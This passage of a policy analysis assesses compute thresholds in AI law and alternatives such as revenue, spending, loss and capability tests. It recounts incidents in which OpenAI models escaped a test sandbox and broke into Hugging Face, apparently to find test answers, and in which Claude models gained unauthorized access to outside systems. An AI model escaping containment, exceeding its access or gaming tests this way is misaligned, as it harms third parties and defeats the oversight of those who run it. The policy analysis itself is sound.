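| First year | 2% | – | 2% |
| Second year, no preparation | 2% | 9.5% | 11.3% |
| Second year, defenses prevent 80% | 2% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Second year, defenses prevent 10% | 2% | 8.6% | 10.5% |

A rule that applied only to the leader would cover all the risk in the first year. Without preparation, it would cover only about a sixth in the second, when the leader contributes 2 percentage points of expected catastrophes and the 20 followers contribute 0.5 each, or 10 in total. Together, the followers become the larger source of risk as soon as each is more than a twentieth as risky as the leader. If the danger were purely relative, however, each follower's risk would be close to zero by the time it arrived, and a rule for the leader would be enough.

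The probabilities are invented, and the followers' risks may not be independent. If all 20 models had the same weakness and failed under the same conditions, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be much lower than 9.5%, though a catastrophe might then involve several models at once. A follower could also be riskier than the leader, especially if its developer publishes the parameters, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. Twenty is a realistic number of followers, since *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that by 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 used in 2020.

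### What warning time is worth

The lag between leader and followers is useful if people learn of the danger early and can act on it. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, when governments know what attackers will soon be able to do with widely available AI and can prepare.

Pilz and colleagues call the same interval the critical period, and their policy recommendations depend on it. They recommend that governments oversee the largest developers and require them to evaluate their models and assess the risks. Developers would share the results with governments and help build defenses before the ability spreads. They also want companies that rent out computing power to know who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and be able to shut down a model that is causing harm. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and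 Pilz add that this oversight can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

Laws such as California's SB 53 fit the first part of that plan, but a report about the leader's model reduces the risk from a follower's model only if someone acts on it.

Bernardi and colleagues study how people could reduce harm from AI without changing which models exist or who has them. They group these measures by when they take effect. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by keeping staff contact details private. Defense makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff or limiting who can see sensitive files. Remedy reduces the damage after a successful attack. A company might keep false documents on its servers so that a thief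 can't tell which stolen files are real.

These measures become more important as dangerous abilities spread. Bernardi and colleagues argue that rules aimed at an absolute level of capability would cover more and more small developers, and one day perhaps individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Rules aimed at the leading models may remain feasible for longer, but society would still have to deal with the developers that follow.

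Against cyberattacks, Toner suggests using the interval to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, build defensive tools with the best available models and plan for recovery from a major attack. Against biological threats, the suggestions include vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. Toner offers these as examples and leaves the choice of measures to specialists.

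Defenders did use some of the time after April 2026. Anthropic gave security researchers limited access to Mythos Preview when it unveiled the model. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September software makers were fixing flaws at record rates and officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The head of the NCSC said the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These fixes help only once people install them. The NCSC thinks established good practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, which suggests that poor basic security was a bigger problem for many victims than a lack of warning.

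Testing can take up much of the interval before open-weight models follow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, at least two months later. If open-weight models follow in four to seven months, that delay takes up about 30% to 50% of the interval. The government and OpenAI may have known the results earlier, but the companies that needed to improve their defenses didn't have them until then. A range that takes five months to build also has to be built before the model exists, or open-weight models may follow before the test is ready.

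Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the adaptation buffer. One is to delay the spread of a new ability for a limited time, for example by keeping the first models private. The other is to forecast dangers earlier, through trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. The plan could still fail if several new dangers arrived at once, or if somebody discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case there would be almost no buffer, because attackers would already have the models.

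Toner doesn't apply this strategy to loss of control. Societies have long experience of adapting to people who misuse new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Pilz and colleagues also warn that a developer may not be able to use an advanced model for defense if it can't control the model.

### When attackers keep the advantage

Advance warning helps much less if attackers keep the advantage after defenders have prepared. One hope is that the leader's better models will protect everyone from weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before a follower's model can exploit them. The leader can also run many more copies of its models, so it might keep a defensive advantage even after they stop improving. Toner thinks this approach can work in some cases but treats it as only one part of preparation.

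The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that AI would help attackers more for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Martin reports that Chismon doesn't think autonomous defensive systems are mature enough to rely on. The defenders' disadvantage may be temporary, since better tools and basic security would reduce it.

In biology, the disadvantage may last. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Even if it could, doctors would need time to test the cure and manufacturers to produce it. In the example with 20 followers, a year of preparation that prevents only 10% of catastrophes lowers their combined risk from 9.5% to 8.6%. A second year of warning would help little if there were still no effective defense.

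For these dangers, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to limit the spread before it begins. Developers could give selected researchers controlled access to a model instead of publishing its parameters. They could also agree to pause, but this works best while few developers have the ability. A longer pause would require increasingly strict control of computing resources as training became cheaper, and even that might not stop the spread.

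Toner objects to making permanent restrictions the main response to misuse, because they would have to reach more people every year and would still fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that even nuclear controls have required a large international system, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, but an AI model has no equivalent ingredient once its parameters are public.

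A biological weapon requires physical materials. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop some attackers whichever model they used. Governments wouldn't need to find every capable model, but the controls would have to cover enough suppliers that an attacker couldn't order elsewhere. They offer no protection against cyberattacks, which require only a computer and a connection to the target.

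## How have legal thresholds performed, and what could change?

The fixed-line claim is that a fixed FLOP threshold written into law will keep covering the models that pose the risk. Two such thresholds have been in force long enough to have a track record. The EU's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP began to apply in August 2025, and California's law, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, took effect on 1 January 2026. Six months later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and California's law didn't require OpenAI to report it.

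### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could hack with their usual safeguards turned off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

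KQED explains that SB 53 required no report because developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that California's review attributes the lack of a required report to reliance on the 10^26 threshold.

KQED is right to attribute the missing report to the harm test. A developer has to report an incident only if it involved a frontier model and is of a kind the statute lists. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Because that threshold is a level of harm rather than compute, OpenAI would have had nothing to report even if the legislature had set the compute threshold at 10^24 FLOP.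 Nobody was hurt, and the damage didn't approach $1 billion. If the legislature had kept 10^26 but dropped the harm test, whether the company had to report would depend on the models' training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published.

The exclusion of evaluations is less clear-cut. The statute covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured. It exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption didn't apply. But the lawyer would also have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, and breaking out of a test environment isn't obviously deception.

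An earlier California bill shows how much the reporting test matters. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, but it would have made developers report incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if that harm had not happened. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident if the models were above the threshold. Pho reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, thinks Newsom should have chosen it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 looked only at the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same limitation.

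SB 53 probably covers OpenAI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that a few models had passed 10^26 by October 2025, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaching SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The accusation depends on the law covering OpenAI.

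The harm test also conflicts with the legislature's stated reason for collecting reports. According to its findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature wanted timely reports so that the government could respond when advanced capabilities emerge. Reports required only after an injury or a billion-dollar loss will often come too late for that.

### What California now proposes

On 18 November 2026 California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Governor Newsom had ordered in September. Its recommendations, as the governor lists them, address both explanations. The state would expand incident reporting and set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order them to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without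 human input.

If standards applied to every AI company, the basic duties would no longer depend on the compute threshold, which fits McCandlish's account. But the governor's announcement gives other reasons for acting, citing companies' efforts to have AI build its own successors, and dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments. The listed recommendations include no new compute figure.

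A baseline for everyone also leaves a problem that compute thresholds were meant to solve. A university group can report a serious incident to the state, but it can't afford independent testing at every stage of a project. If California adopts the recommendations, it will have to either keep the common standards cheap or choose some way to decide who must meet the expensive ones.

The decision may come soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has updated the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set a federal minimum. The bill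 now treats AI that improves itself as a separate category of catastrophic risk (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

### The record on misses

The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about the fixed-line claim, because the law would not have required a report at any compute threshold. Anthropic's disclosure is much better evidence, because it means some models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier in 2026. California's threshold therefore missed part of the frontier in the law's first year in force.

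Some of SB 53's duties apply to the developer, and others apply only to models above the compute threshold. If Anthropic has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer and must report critical incidents. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could legally release a smaller Claude without one. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, so the gap would matter more with a company that preferred to publish nothing.

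The disclosure also troubles people who want international limits on AI. backslashN discusses a proposal called Plan A, whose designers reasoned that developers could safely publish new algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters become a concern sooner, and backslashN wonders whether unmonitored ones are already nearly dangerous. Such clusters would still have to be fairly large. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 9,500 H100s for a year if the chips work at a third of their top speed, and a run of 10^25 needs about 950.

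DeepSeek's models were an early example of what a legal threshold can miss. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2025 that they fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those tests measured how easily someone could manipulate the models, so they are stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of dangerous abilities.

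In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm that runs on publicly available local AI models and adapts its strategy as it spreads. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider the worm more concerning than the escape of OpenAI's models, even though it was only a demonstration. The escape happened at a company that could investigate and change its procedures, but no company can do that when the model runs on the attacker's own machine.

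The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has done better, since it is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it. It would cover any of the 2026 Claude models that took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came near the frontier in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 consolidation of the AI Act.

### How many models will the thresholds cover?

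A threshold can also fail by covering too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). They projected total training compute and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns.

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. Forecasts like Kumar and Manning's assume that developers will keep scaling up training runs at roughly the same pace. If many companies follow Anthropic and reach the frontier below 10^26, the count above 10^26 will be lower than forecast, and more models will fall between the EU's threshold and California's.

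Many of these two or three hundred models may be worth checking if the aim is to catch any model above a fixed level of danger, though most would be false alarms if the aim is to catch only the few near the frontier. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2028 would then be as capable as one trained with 10^28 FLOP in late 2025, about 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. Even if the compute needed falls only threefold a year, the equivalent is 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than half the Grok-3 estimate. Some of the 2028 models will be specialized or badly trained, but a regulator who was worried about the leading models of 2025 would have reason to look at many of them.

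California's procedure for changing its threshold is slow compared with these rates. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state adjust the definition by regulation, but the legislature replaced that power with an annual report, according to the California Assembly. If the review due by 1 January 2027 recommends a lower threshold and the legislature agrees that autumn, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, an ability that needed 10^26 FLOP at the time of the review would need 10^25 by then, so a threshold of 10^25 would only just cover it when the change took effect and would be too high afterwards.

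### Three models to test the alternatives

Proposals to replace or repair the threshold are easier to compare when applied to specific models. Suppose the following three models all reach the same level of danger.

A large company with revenue of $20 billion trains an efficient model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A mid-sized company with revenue of $200 million spends $150 million a year on AI and publishes the parameters of a distilled model. Training that model takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.4 × 10^24 including the compute a stronger model used to write training text for it. A small laboratory with no revenue and a budget of $3 million finds a new algorithm and trains a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, Steven Byrnes's guess for a brain-like system. The table shows which of these models each rule would select for closer examination.

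| Rule | Large company's efficient model | Mid-sized company's distilled model | Small laboratory's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws today: 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No |
| EU law today: 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Yes | Only by designation | Only by designation |
| 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | Yes | No | No |
| A tenth of the largest known training run | Yes, for now | No | No |
| A set level of pretraining loss | Probably | Probably not | Unclear |
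| Company revenue above $500 million | Yes | No | No |
| Company spending, as in a Michigan bill | Yes | Yes, for now | No |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Yes | If somebody tests it | If somebody tests it |

### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. The large company's efficient model would be well above this threshold, and developers could still calculate their total compute in advance.

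David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers. At $2 an hour for an H100, compute for a run of that size costs about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Anthropic's proposal addresses the objection by applying only to large developers. If "large" still means more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a start-up could pass 10^25 without taking on any of the new duties.

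But the same exemption also covers the distilled model. Its developer earns too little for the rule to apply, even if the model had taken ten times as much compute. Removing the exemption wouldn't help much, because the model is below 10^25 by the Commission's count. A threshold low enough to include it, say 4 × 10^24, would cover more small developers and strengthen Sacks's objection. No practical compute threshold would cover the small laboratory's model.

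Any fixed number also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes a worry that companies will stay slightly below 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to avoid the revenue limit. The scaling formula from the meek-models paper gives a sense of what this would cost them. With its exponent of 0.155, cutting compute by 10% raises the part of the loss that training can remove by

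0.9^(−0.155) − 1 ≈ 1.6%

A developer planning 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore avoid California's threshold at almost no cost, while one planning 3 × 10^26 would face an increase of about 19%. So gaming is mainly a problem near the threshold, and lowering it to 10^25 would change which developers are near it.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

Legislators could define the threshold as a share of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning studied a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the yearly number above a fixed threshold keeps growing. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a steady number, and the legislature wouldn't need to pass a new law every time training runs grew.

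The largest run with a reliable estimate is still Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. That would cover the large company's efficient model, at 8 × 10^25. If Anthropic then trained its next model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov guesses it will, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 and no longer cover an identical model, even though that model would be just as dangerous.

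A single wasteful run would have the same effect. If a company used 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train a disappointing model, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and better models that its competitors trained efficiently would fall below it. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, so developers would have to report their compute totals in confidence. Each developer would need to know the current threshold before planning a run.

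A threshold that rises with the frontier suits a law about frontier models, but it moves in the wrong direction for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, because distilled models and models from small laboratories fall further below it every year.

### A threshold based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. These would be limits on development, but a government could use the same measurements to decide which models need examination.

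Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a legal threshold because it reflects better methods as well as larger runs. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter from METR who prefers loss for this reason. A large company couldn't avoid a limit on loss merely by training more efficiently.

A developer could avoid a threshold based on pretraining loss by using reinforcement learning, which that loss doesn't reflect. According to Lorica, Anthropic sees two problems with a limit on pretraining. Developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and might then advance faster than before when the limit was lifted.

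Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties with using loss that Pachocki names. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it isn't tied to evaluations that anyone could act on, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Testing models on the same text and measuring loss per character can solve part of the comparison problem. Suppose company A's model has a loss of 0.90 per token and its tokens average four characters, while company B's has a loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average three. B's model looks better per token, but A's loss per character is 0.225 and B's is 0.267, so A's model is better at predicting the text. A regulator would have to choose the text and keep it secret, or developers could train on it.

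Larsen and colleagues think a simple limit on loss would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. They point out that it relies on a concrete number, which makes it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They would include it in a larger set of rules.

The distilled model would probably escape a threshold based on pretraining loss. Much of its ability comes from a stronger model's answers, and it might predict ordinary text no better than many harmless models do. A regulator could download its parameters and measure the loss, but training after pretraining changes how a model predicts text, so the result would be hard to interpret unless the company had also published the version from before that training. The small laboratory's model might not be a text predictor, in which case it would have no pretraining loss to compare.

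### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should single out companies by characteristics such as their spending on AI research, rather than models by their training compute. Many risks, they say, come from how a company operates as a whole, including how it protects its models from theft and what it does with models it hasn't released.

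The Hugging Face incident supports them on this point, because it involved an unreleased model and the failures were in how OpenAI contained and monitored a test. California's proposed power over AI that designs its own successors also supports them, since no single model's compute total shows how much research a company has handed over to AI. The Carnegie Endowment lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape SB 53's effects for years.

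A spending test would easily include Anthropic, whatever it did to make training cheaper. Even if research took only a tenth of its compute and infrastructure spending, which You puts at close to $40 billion a year, that would be about $4 billion a year.

Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but it is a poorer guide to what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars with no product to sell. A revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt a company like that however much it spent on research, as well as the mid-sized company in the example.

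State legislators have tried basing thresholds on spending. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that had no compute threshold and covered anyone who had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model. An earlier version of New York's law also covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. At the rental price used above, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

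The Michigan test would therefore cover the mid-sized company, which spends $150 million a year and whose distilled model costs about $6.8 million in compute. But if a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, as the meek-models paper assumes, the same training run would cost about $4.9 million a year later. The test would then no longer cover the company unless the cost of the stronger model's answers or other expenses counted toward the total. Unlike a limit in FLOP, a limit in dollars exempts larger training runs as chips get cheaper.

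Company tests also produce a different kind of false alarm. A bank or carmaker might meet them by spending $100 million a year on AI and $5 million on a model that detects fraud or steers a car. Accountants would also have to decide what counts as AI research and which affiliates to include. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund, and its own accounts might show only part of what its owners spend. A law could exempt companies that build only narrow systems, but legislators would then have to judge models again.

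The small laboratory would escape all of these tests. A run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $34,000, and no government could regulate everyone who spends that much on computing.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability test measures what legislators are worried about, or something close to it. If all three models can help with the same attack, a good test would identify all three, regardless of who made them or how.

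Cost is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. On AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429. At that price, giving ten attempts to each of 306 models, the top of Kumar and Manning's range for 10^25, would cost about $1.3 million. That excludes the work of building the range, setting up each model and interpreting the results. Tests of biological abilities may need expert graders or trials with people, which would cost far more.

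Qualified testers may also be scarce. California has passed two laws that could help, according to Governor Gavin Newsom. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Newsom has ordered state agencies to implement both faster.

Capability tests can be dangerous, as when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during one. Requiring many more companies to run such tests would create more chances for an escape, and some of those companies would have less experience than OpenAI in containing models. Regulators would have to set standards for the test environment before requiring the tests. They could also start with milder tests and require the riskier ones only for models that scored well.

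A testing requirement would be easy to apply to the large company, since the regulator knows that it exists and can ask for results before release. The distilled model is harder to deal with because its developer might publish the parameters before anybody had tested them, and regulators couldn't recall the copies by designating the model afterwards. If officials tested every popular open-weight model on the day it came out, they would at least know sooner what attackers could do.

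Somebody has to notice the small laboratory's model before anyone can test it. An unusually strong result from a small run would be a reason to look, if the researchers published it. Incident reports could reveal other cases. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting on open models and AI agents, which frontier laws largely leave out. By early 2026 people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and about half of the downloads were for agents designed to work in unconstrained environments. Reports from the users and victims of such agents don't depend on the developer's cooperation or on a compute total. But they arrive only after something has gone wrong, and if a laboratory kept its model to itself, people outside might have no reason to report it.
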